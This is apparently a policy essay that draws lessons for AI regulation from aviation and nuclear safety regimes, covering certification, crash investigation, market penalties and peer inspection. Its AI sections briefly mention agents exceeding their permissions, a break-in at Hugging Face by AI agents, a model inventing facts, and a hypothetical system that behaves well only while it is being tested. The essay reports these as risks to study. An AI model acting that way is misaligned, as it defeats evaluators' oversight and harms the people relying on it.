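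Regulators cannot anticipate every problem through certification, so investigators look for the causes of the accidents that still happen. Under the 1926 act, the Commerce Department both ran the airways and investigated crashes on them, so it might have to find fault with itself. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1974, on the grounds that an investigator had to be independent of every other agency. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* says that recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 recommendations it has closed, including those on railways, ships and other transport. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says that IATA, the airlines' trade association,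 worries that late investigation reports are holding back improvements.

Most mistakes do not end in an accident, and the people who make them have good reason to keep quiet. Pilots, controllers and others can therefore report errors and hazards without fear of punishment. People might hesitate to report problems without a guarantee of anonymity, according to Gizmodo. In the United States, such reports have gone since 1976 to a system run by NASA, which has no power to take away a pilot's licence.

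Airlines also collect data from ordinary flights, so analysts can see when planes are approaching a particular runway too fast or badly aligned and warn crews before one crashes. Pooling data from every airline makes these warnings more useful, since one airline may see the problem only a few times. In 1997, the FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to find and reduce risks before accidents happen. Rival airlines can cooperate on this because information about a dangerous approach rarely reveals a commercial secret. An AI developer that explains exactly how its model went wrong may give away more, including details of how it trains its models.

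### How much safer flying became

ICAO and IATA both publish recent accident figures, but they count accidents differently. IATA (2026) recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, killing 394 people on board. Averages over several years show the trend better. TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026) cites IATA averages of one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, so the rate fell by more than a third in about a decade.

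A single year's accident figures can be misleading. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the fatal accident rate in ICAO's series fell from 0.27 per million departures in 2024 to 0.11 in 2025. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, because one Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 260 people. ICAO (2025) reports 72 deaths in 2023.

Flying has clearly become thousands of times safer over the past century. In 1921 the Air Mail Service lost one life for about every 2,700 flying hours, assuming its planes averaged 100 miles an hour, which was about their top speed. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an essay on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns of human extinction from AI, puts the recent American record at about one fatal accident per twenty million flying hours. The comparison is rough, because mail pilots and airline passengers faced very different conditions and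 deaths are not the same as fatal accidents.

It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from regulation. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), an undergraduate history thesis, argues that creating the FAA and an independent NTSB was necessary for lasting progress. ICAO credits both its standards and better technology. Engines, navigation and weather forecasting improved over the same decades, and there is no unregulated modern airline industry for comparison. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that flying is now so safe that somewhat looser rules might save lives overall, because cheaper tickets would lead people to fly instead of drive, and driving is more dangerous. This suggests that regulators have gone beyond what customers would demand.

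### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

In 2020, Will Hunt studied whether competition over AI was eroding this culture of safety. His report for the University of California, Berkeley, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, combined interviews with people in the industry with an analysis of how aviation was using automation. According to *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020), Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety and instead saw a gentle race to the top in safety standards.

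The race was also slow. Airlines have thin profit margins and could save money through automation, but they were using it mainly for jobs such as planning routes and predicting when parts would need maintenance, not to control the aircraft. Certification takes a long time, and regulators had not agreed on how to demonstrate that an AI system was safe, so firms hesitated to deploy the technology before standards existed. Much of the caution Hunt observed may therefore have been a response to the safety regime.

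This race to the top also differs from the one that Anthropic describes, because aviation firms avoid competing on safety in public. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Accidents such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes can hurt the whole industry's reputation, so firms have an interest in raising standards together and in not drawing attention to the danger.

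Hunt's findings are preliminary, and people who work in aviation have an obvious reason to say that safety comes first. His study also can't show how the same firms would behave without regulators, because the industry had been regulated for more than ninety years. The study is better evidence that a mature safety regime can survive the arrival of AI than that competition would create one.

Hunt suggests developing standards first in uses where mistakes do little harm, then moving to critical systems. This is hard to apply to frontier developers because a general-purpose model can reach both kinds of user on the day of its release.

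### Certifying a model without a fixed use

Several people have proposed borrowing parts of the aviation regime for AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw their licences. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB.

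A type certificate makes sense because regulators know what an airliner is for. They can specify its maximum weight, its speed and the weather it must withstand, and test it against those limits. A general-purpose AI model has no such limits, since it may be used to draft a contract or to control somebody's computer. Its developer does not know in advance what customers will build with it.

Regulators could instead certify each application, such as a system that helps doctors read scans. They could treat the underlying model as a component, much as the 1926 act provided for certifying major aircraft parts as well as whole aircraft. This could work reasonably well for reliability, but even narrow systems are difficult to certify. Gupta mentions that automation for landing planes in poor visibility remained in limited use, partly because regulators had no established way to evaluate it in varied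 conditions. Landing a plane is a far more tightly defined task than most of the work people give to a chatbot.

Approving applications does little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon will not choose the certified medical product. To prevent it, a regulator would have to test whether the model itself can do certain forbidden things despite its safeguards. Passing shows only that the testers found no way around the safeguards. NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance that a crewed launch will kill the crew. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers cannot yet estimate a model's risk with anywhere near that confidence.

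The FAA can also ground every aircraft of a type it has approved if it later discovers a fault. A government could order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but it has no comparable power over copies that people have already downloaded.

Airline certification would probably transfer to AI better than aircraft certification. A regulator doesn't need to foresee every use of a model to check whether its developer tests it properly, protects it from theft, reports incidents and has the authority and staff to stop a release. Such a licence would not prove that a model is safe, but it could prevent the least careful developers from selling one.

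### Investigating what went wrong

Air crash investigators can often trace a failure to a particular part. If Anyone Builds It quotes a report on an engine failure that began with a crack in fan blade number 13, which had been through 32,636 flight cycles. The investigators examined the metal, found that the crack had started near where engineers had predicted the greatest stress, and compared it with other cracked blades. Their findings helped engineers look for the same fault in other engines of the same type, and by August 2019 inspections had identified 15 more cracked blades.

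If an AI developer keeps good records, accident investigators can recover the instructions a model received and the actions it took, much as they recover a plane's data from its flight recorder. They can also run an identical copy of the model through the same situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a crashed plane.

Investigators will usually find it much harder to explain why the model acted as it did. No single part has broken, and the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Interpretability researchers are trying to make sense of those numbers, but for now an investigator may be able to reproduce a failure without knowing whether a proposed fix removes the cause or only hides it in the situations already tested. Independence is also a problem, because outsiders depend on the developer for the model and its records unless a law gives them access.

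### Learning from accidents that society can survive

Aviation became safe partly by correcting what had gone wrong in each crash. The crashes were terrible for the people on board, but the rest of society survived to learn from them. The danger also fell mainly on customers and crew. In the Ahmedabad crash, for example, 241 of the 260 people killed were on the plane. Airlines therefore had a commercial reason to care about most of the people they put at risk, which would not be true of an AI developer whose model helped start an epidemic.

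If Anyone Builds It makes a more radical objection. It argues that with AI far more capable than people, "humans can't learn by trial and error this time", because the first serious loss of control could kill everyone, leaving no investigation board to learn from it. The objection doesn't apply to everyday errors or even to large but limited disasters, so its weight depends on how likely one thinks such a final accident is.

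The usual reply is that AI also fails in small ways, and that people can learn from those failures first. A model that invents a bank account for a vending machine business does little damage, and society easily survived even the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents. Modern aviation partly supports this reply, because the industry now learns a great deal from near misses and ordinary flights instead of waiting for a crash before looking for problems.

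Near misses are informative in aviation because they often have the same causes as crashes. A plane that approaches too fast may land safely or run off the end of the runway. The same may be true of some AI failures, such as agents exceeding their permissions. It is less certain for a future system that can recognise a test and behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Researchers might then learn little about the most serious failure from the failures of weaker models.

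Safety warnings help only if someone has the money and authority to act on them. American aviation had eighty mid-air collisions before the one over the Grand Canyon, and experts had been calling for better traffic control for years, but the agency responsible lacked the budget and political standing to provide it in time.

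## Whether markets punish unsafe airlines and aircraft makers

Aviation safety regulation developed alongside the market, so it is hard to tell how much safety customer pressure would have produced without it. Economists have tried to find out by studying how passengers and investors react to crashes. If passengers avoid an airline after a crash or its share price collapses, airlines have a strong reason to be careful even when regulators aren't checking.

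Much of this research uses event studies. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved in the days after a plane crash if they had followed the rest of the stock market, and attribute the difference from the actual movement to the crash. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a fall relative to the market is a rough measure of how much future profit they think the company has lost.

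### What a crash costs an airline

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. Rose (1991), reviewing this research in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over two days in the 62 cases with passengers on board. She puts the loss at about $12 million in 1990 dollars, while Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give $4.5 million for the same study. Borenstein and Zimmerman call the loss quite small compared with the total cost of an accident to society. Even the higher figure would be only $120,000 per death in a crash that killed 100 people.

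The loss is so small partly because insurers pay for most of the direct damage. But an airline can't insure against passengers who stop booking, so Borenstein and Zimmerman also compared traffic after each crash with the traffic they would have expected without it. They found virtually no loss of traffic after crashes before 1978, when the US government still controlled fares and routes. After 13 later accidents, the airline lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this result was only marginally statistically significant.

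Passengers elsewhere may react more strongly. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage's chapter on airline economics, cites a study of Taiwan in which airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash. Their rivals also lost about 5% for a time, which suggests that some people stopped flying altogether.

The American traffic losses were brief, but Rose estimates that they cost airlines more than $100 million in revenue per accident, far more than the fall in share value. She can't fully explain the gap and warns that the revenue estimate is very uncertain, but a crash may hurt an airline more than the fall in its share price suggests.

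Investors may also care who was to blame. Mitchell and Maloney, whose work Rose reviews, found that airlines' shares fell about 2.3% over two days after 34 crashes caused by pilot error. They fell about half as much after 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a real difference. Mitchell and Maloney attributed a third to a half of the loss after pilot-error crashes to higher insurance premiums. Moses and Savage, however, write that insurers usually based premiums on the whole industry's record, which would reward a careful airline much less.

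Recent results are mixed. *Turbulence Ahead?* (Businskyte, 2025), a student thesis on accidents worldwide since 2015, found no statistically significant effect on share prices on the day of an accident or immediately afterwards. Alcaide, Celani and colleagues, however, found a significant effect on Lufthansa's value after a plane operated by its subsidiary Germanwings crashed in 2015. American Airlines' shares fell 4.5% within days of the fatal crash in Washington in January 2025, but analysts expected no lasting harm, according to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025).

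Airlines may still have reason to fear market punishment even if the penalties observed are small. Rose points out that passengers already expect a crash now and then, so they may learn nothing new about an airline from one accident. They might still abandon an airline that they caught neglecting safety. If every airline knows this and behaves well, researchers will never observe the punishment, so crash data alone can't show whether the threat exists. Scheraga and Ornstein (1991), in *Market forces and airline safety*, are more sceptical. They attribute the share price movements to short-term trading and conclude that these give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

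### What a crash costs an aircraft maker

An aircraft maker should have more to lose than an airline, because a flaw in one plane may exist in every plane of the same design. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structural integrity. Chalk argued that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of this loss, so the market must have imposed some of it.

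Rose doubts this, because one disaster may have driven much of the result. In May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Shares in its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10% over the next four days, and by another 10% when the FAA withdrew the plane's certificate and grounded every DC-10. Investors may have been pricing in the cost of grounding and redesign from the start. Chalk's data showed no statistically significant effect for accidents involving Boeing or Lockheed planes.

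Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, and early reports blamed the design of its hydraulic system. This time McDonnell Douglas shares fell by 0.9% on the first trading day, when the whole market fell by 0.7%. About one in three travellers who booked in the first two weeks avoided the DC-10, but after eight weeks its bookings were within 10% of their level before the crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

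The Boeing 737 MAX was a more recent and far more expensive case. Boeing launched it in 2011, months after Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient version of its rival A320. Designing a new aircraft would have taken longer, so Boeing fitted larger engines to a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their 737 pilots in simulators, which gave it a reason to play down the change.

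The FAA could have been a check on these pressures, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A MAX crashed off Indonesia in late 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia a few months later, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had set off the software. Competition had tempted Boeing to cut corners and exposed a weakness in the safety regime meant to stop it.

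The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020, according to Fortune (2020). AirInsight's *The unanswered question for Boeing* (2020) reports that by January 2020 Boeing put the additional costs of the accidents and the grounding at just under $19 billion. That is hundreds of times the average loss that Chalk found, even allowing for inflation. Customers imposed little of it directly, because the grounding kept Boeing from delivering the planes it had built and kept airlines from flying the ones they already owned.

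Before the 737 MAX returned to service, only 14% of passengers surveyed by Atmosphere Research, a travel research firm, said they would definitely fly on it within six months of its return. More than two in five said they would pay more or take a less convenient flight to avoid it, according to Travel Market Report's *Many consumers don't want to fly the 737 Max when it returns*. The firm's president, Henry Harteveldt, told Skift (2021) that far fewer people would actively avoid the plane than said they would.

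He seems to have been right. United reported few requests to switch planes and American reported normal bookings, according to TravelGumbo's *Flyers OK with 737 MAX*. Both airlines had an interest in reassuring people, but *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, an MIT thesis, also found no statistically significant effect on bookings for two routes. However, passengers do sometimes react to accidents. According to RealClearMarkets' *When Boeing's 737 Max Returns to the Skies* (2020), Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018.

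Boeing did lose ground to Airbus. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares deliveries of the 737 with those of the A320 family. The 737's share of the combined total fell from 48% in 2018 to 9% in 2020, and had recovered to only 31% by 2024. These figures partly reflect what Boeing was able to deliver, because the grounding lasted for most of 2020, and a strike and FAA limits on production held back output in 2024.

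Airlines were slow to abandon the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said in January 2020 that his customers still thought the plane made business sense. Airlines had few alternatives, since only Airbus made a comparable plane in large numbers and it already had years of orders to fill. An expert buyer can recognise a safety problem and still stay with the supplier if switching is slow and expensive.

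The FAA's production limits followed another accident, in January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. In *The "Blowout Effect"*, Beyer examined 19 aviation companies and found that the accident reduced share values across the industry by nearly 5%, an example of shared reputation.

### Why airlines rarely compete on safety

The main airlines in a region have safety records that are statistically indistinguishable, and they hardly ever mention safety in their advertising. Companies in most industries try to stand out, and Savage shows that in theory airlines should too. If one airline offered exceptional safety at a high fare and another offered less safety at a low fare, both would earn more than if they sold the same thing and competed on price.

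His main explanation is that passengers can't observe how safe an airline is. A traveller can compare fares and legroom in minutes, but crashes are too rare to be a basis for ranking the major airlines, and it is often unclear whether the airline was to blame. Information about training and maintenance is hard to obtain, and even professionals don't know exactly how much a given amount of training or maintenance reduces the risk. If passengers can't recognise a safer airline, they won't pay more to fly with it, so the airline can't recover what it spent on the extra safety.

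This doesn't push every airline down to the lowest possible safety standard. Savage thinks passengers can recognise and avoid a notoriously dangerous airline. Regulation also rules out the cheapest and most dangerous options, which makes airlines more alike.

An airline would still spend something on safety if passengers took no interest in it, because crashes are expensive. Savage writes the expected safety cost of a flight as

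e(S) + (1 − S)D

S is the probability that the flight does not crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline. Greater safety raises the first part and lowers the second. Suppose that a crash costs the airline $400 million. Suppose also that keeping the risk at one crash per million flights costs $400 a flight, and that every halving of the risk doubles this cost:

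| Crash risk per flight | Prevention, e(S) | Expected crash cost, (1 − S)D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $400 | $400 | $800 |
| 1 in 2 million | $800 | $200 | $1,000 |

The airline would choose a risk of one in a million, where the combined cost of prevention and crashes is lowest. Reducing the risk further would cost the airline more than it saved by avoiding crashes.

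That level of safety may be too low for everyone else. If a crash costs society a total of $1.6 billion, the best risk with these invented numbers is one in two million, half the risk the airline would choose. Pressure from passengers would close only a little of the gap. If a crash also cost the airline $100 million in lost business, similar to Rose's estimate of lost revenue, the airline would reduce its chosen risk by only about 11%.

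Insurance could easily have a larger effect, and make airlines less safe. If an insurer covered $300 million of the original $400 million and charged a premium that did not depend on the airline's record, the airline would count only the remaining $100 million. It would then choose a risk of one in 500,000, twice the previous level.

D, too, depends on the law as well as the market, because the law determines how much an airline owes injured passengers and people on the ground.

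### Whether airlines cut safety when money is short

If passengers can't see how much an airline spends on safety, it can spend less and keep charging the same fare. The savings come immediately, while a crash may be years away. This is most tempting for a company in financial trouble, which may not expect to be in business by then.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) with its accident rate the following year, controlling for factors such as flight length and the airline's experience. In a later review, she reports that an operating margin 5 percentage points higher was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones.

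Using the previous year's profits reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect, since an accident can itself reduce profits. The pattern also held when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which is evidence against the idea that well-managed airlines are simply both safer and more profitable. The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests this may be because regulators watch large airlines more closely, or because these airlines can borrow more easily in bad years.

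Later studies partly agree. Savage describes a study of 30 American airlines between 1980 and 2002 with very similar results, but also a study of 120 Canadian airlines in which the more profitable small airlines had more accidents. Madsen may be able to explain the conflict. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its financial target, according to BYU, his university. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that the airline's results were above or below the target. He suspects that people take risks, perhaps without realising it, when a goal is within reach.

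In *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, Stamolampros (2022) studied the whole American airline industry between 1990 and 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules when fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers were cutting back on safety. But the link with accidents was statistically significant only with the three-month delay, which weakens the evidence.

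Even if financial pressure makes airlines less safe, price competition evidently did not make flying more dangerous overall after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978. Airlines still had to obey the FAA's safety rules. Rose reports that the accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before it, a decline in line with the long-term trend. The comparison can't show what would have happened if the government had abolished the safety rules too.

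Deregulation also brought in new airlines, and their record is harder to interpret. Barnett and Higgins, whose study Rose reviews, estimated that between 1979 and 1986 a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. The new airlines were almost 14 times as dangerous on this measure, but their figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Most studies that counted all accidents, not just fatal ones, found that newcomers were no worse than established airlines. Savage adds that the newcomers of the early 1990s did have a noticeably worse record.

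Stricter rules seem to have helped where safety was weakest. In the late 1970s, the FAA tightened its requirements for commuter airlines, which flew small planes on short routes. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half from 1970–78 to 1979–85, according to Rose, and most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather. The new rules covered maintenance, equipment and training, so they probably contributed to the improvement.

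### Should AI companies advertise safety?

In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) draws a lesson for selling AI from airlines' silence about safety. She argues that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger and makes its whole industry look unsafe. She writes that by the 1930s airlines were already avoiding advertisements that showed mountains, night flying or maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. An aviation security expert she cites says the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people.

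Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake. One of its television advertisements opened with a burning house and later showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. She links such messages to polls showing that Americans have become more suspicious of AI. But the polls don't show that Anthropic's warnings caused this, and Dario Amodei blames the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

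A reputation for safety can also make an accident more expensive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites research by Rhee and Haunschild in which highly regarded firms suffered larger market penalties for each incident. This gives a company a reason to live up to its safety claims, but also a reason to avoid making them.

The comparison with airlines is weak because passengers know that the government licenses airlines, so an airline doesn't need to tell them its planes are safe. An AI developer without similar oversight has to give customers another reason to trust it. If it stops discussing the dangers of its products, customers and regulators may also find it harder to learn about those dangers.

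Business customers are a different audience from holidaymakers, as Gioino concedes when she says that businesses take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence. A company choosing an AI model can run its own tests, ask for evidence and negotiate a contract, which makes it more like an airline buying aircraft than a passenger buying a ticket. Rose describes airlines as knowledgeable, sophisticated buyers. But even airlines with their own pilots and engineers bought the 737 MAX without discovering how dangerous its software was.

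## Nuclear power: limited liability, mutual inspection and rising cost

An airline can usually survive a crash because insurers pay for most of the damage. American utilities could not get that much insurance when they first considered building nuclear reactors. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor. Utilities already knew how to make electricity from coal, so they had little reason to risk bankruptcy by building a reactor. Parts manufacturers were also worried that an accident could bankrupt them.

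### How Congress made reactors insurable

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), liability limits were crucial in establishing the commercial nuclear industry, which still considers them necessary for building new reactors in the United States.

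Companies refused to enter a market in which one accident could ruin them, much as advocates of the commercial argument for safety would expect. But Congress overcame their reluctance by limiting their liability, which did not make an accident less likely.

Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the industry, and there are now two layers of cover. In the first, the owner of each site buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of private insurers. This cost an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors. In the second, if an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all large American reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls these payments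 retrospective premiums, because owners pay them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, they could raise about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge would bring the total for both layers to about $16.3 billion.

Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5 billion of damage. The site's insurers pay $500 million, and reactor owners share the remaining $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with ten reactors elsewhere would owe about $474 million for an accident it had no part in, while the company responsible would owe only $47 million for the reactor that failed. Owners can spread their payments over more than one year, since the law limits annual payments to $24.7 million per reactor.

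Sharing the damages weakens the incentive for a dangerous plant's operator to make it safer, but it gives every other owner a financial reason to care how that operator behaves. The operator can also lose a lot of money from damage to its own site. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. The NRC has since required owners to insure against such cleanup costs, and now sets the minimum at $1.06 billion per site.

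If an accident exhausts both layers, Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims, and the act doesn't specify where the money would come from. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan have exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on liability doesn't limit how much harm an accident can do.

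Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. The Cato Institute's *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002) includes it in the implicit support that has been worth at least tens of billions of dollars to the industry. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than through an ordinary lawsuit, partly because owners must waive most of their legal defences after a severe radioactive release. Insurers were already advancing living expenses to families near Three Mile Island when the governor recommended that some of them leave.

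A cap on liability can be justified. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm that receives only part of a product's benefits should bear only part of the harm. But Congress set the cap at the amount of insurance available to the industry, and there is no particular reason to expect that amount to make companies careful enough.

### The operators start inspecting one another

In March 1979, mechanical failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The Kemeny Commission wanted strict government standards but warned that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It recommended that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in Stoneturn Consultants' study of nuclear safety, *From Three Mile Island to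 the Future* (2011).

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. They had begun planning it before the commission reported, and the report suggested it for the job. *Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, was the first in-depth account of how the industry changed afterwards. Rees found that in the first two decades of nuclear power, utilities had a "fossil fuel mentality" and ran reactors much like coal plants, with little appreciation of how much closer supervision a reactor needs. They also kept to themselves, so plants learned little from each other's experience.

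According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission account of INPO, the industry recognised that all nuclear utilities are "affected by the action of any one". This is an unusually strong form of shared reputation, because a utility could run its reactors perfectly and still lose them if another company's accident turned voters and politicians against nuclear power.

Rees found that the utilities also hoped to escape stricter regulation by the NRC. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, instead emphasises money, arguing that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise that Price-Anderson had turned them into one another's insurers. He may be right about the incentive today, but in 1979 the retrospective premium was at most $5 million per reactor, so the fear of stricter rules or of losing the whole industry was probably more important.

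### How an inspection works

The fullest description of INPO comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied it as a possible model for oil companies after a rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection.

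An inspection took five or six weeks:

1. The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant.
2. It spent two weeks on site, looking at operations, maintenance and engineering and watching the staff handle simulated emergencies.
3. It wrote its report and reviewed the findings with INPO's president.
4. The plant replied with a plan for fixing each problem, and INPO followed up most closely at the worst plants.

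INPO shared useful lessons with the industry after removing the names of the plants involved. It gave each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, and only 10% to 15% received a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. In the American Nuclear Society interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says INPO collects data on equipment, power output and unexpected events, which a company can use to compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

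### Why utilities did what the inspectors wanted

INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The industry responded by giving it more authority. Much of its influence comes from an annual meeting where its president shows the chief executives of all the utilities (26 in 2011) one another's grades. Any executive whose plant had a grade of 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the owners of plants with a grade of 1.

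Embarrassment in front of 25 peers may be more effective than it sounds, because they knew enough to judge an excuse and had a strong interest in the answer. They also offered help, including the loan of experienced staff.

The grades also affect insurance costs. Utilities insure their own property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they own jointly, and NEIL charges less for plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. None had tried by 2011, and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling thought NEIL's board would quickly discuss cancelling the insurance of any member that did. Since the NRC requires this insurance, a utility that lost it would struggle to operate lawfully. INPO membership is therefore close to a commercial necessity, though it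 is nominally voluntary.

The NRC backs up both by inspecting plants itself, and it can fine their owners or order a shutdown. INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged meetings and inspected again, but was not satisfied with the company's response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric then submitted a restart plan, which a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

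Utilities took INPO much more seriously after that. But its inspectors had been complaining for more than two years before the shutdown, so peer pressure alone had not been enough. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill investigation, called INPO an important complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

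### How well peer inspection worked

American reactors became safer to work in and had fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after Three Mile Island. Among workers who received any measurable radiation, the average dose fell by more than 90%, according to Stoneturn Consultants. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Every American utility joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare.

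The quality of government inspection also seems to matter. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC was more likely to send less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. Doubling an inspector's experience raised plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This is a small effect on an indirect measure of safety, but they estimate that it would save the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue.

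Peer inspection and government inspection can also fail together. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that both the plant's operator and the NRC could have prevented this by following their own procedures.

INPO keeps its grades and reports secret from the public so that plant staff will speak openly to inspectors. The campaigner Ralph Nader fought this policy in court for nine years, but INPO won in 1993. In 1985, a review commissioned by the utilities had recommended that INPO name the best plants and those needing special attention. The industry rejected only that recommendation. Stoneturn Consultants argue that publishing the results would make INPO more powerful and more credible. Customers and neighbours cannot use the secret grades, so INPO's influence does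 not depend on public demand for safer electricity.

The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 damaged confidence in reactors everywhere, not only in the Soviet Union. In 1989, operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges peer reviews worldwide. WANO has no single regulator or insurer to back it and depends much more on its members' cooperation. Tokyo Electric, which ran the Fukushima plant, was a member. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster, even though companies formally complied with the rules.

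### Did the profit motive make reactors less safe?

American electricity reform provided an unusual test of whether competition harms safety. Until the late 1990s, utilities owned most reactors, and regulators set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. About half of the reactors then passed to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

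Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how safety changed at the reactors that changed hands and at those that stayed with regulated utilities. If, for example, dangerous incidents fell by 40% at the first group and by 25% at the second, the method would attribute only the extra 15 percentage points to the change in ownership. Hausman also accounted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

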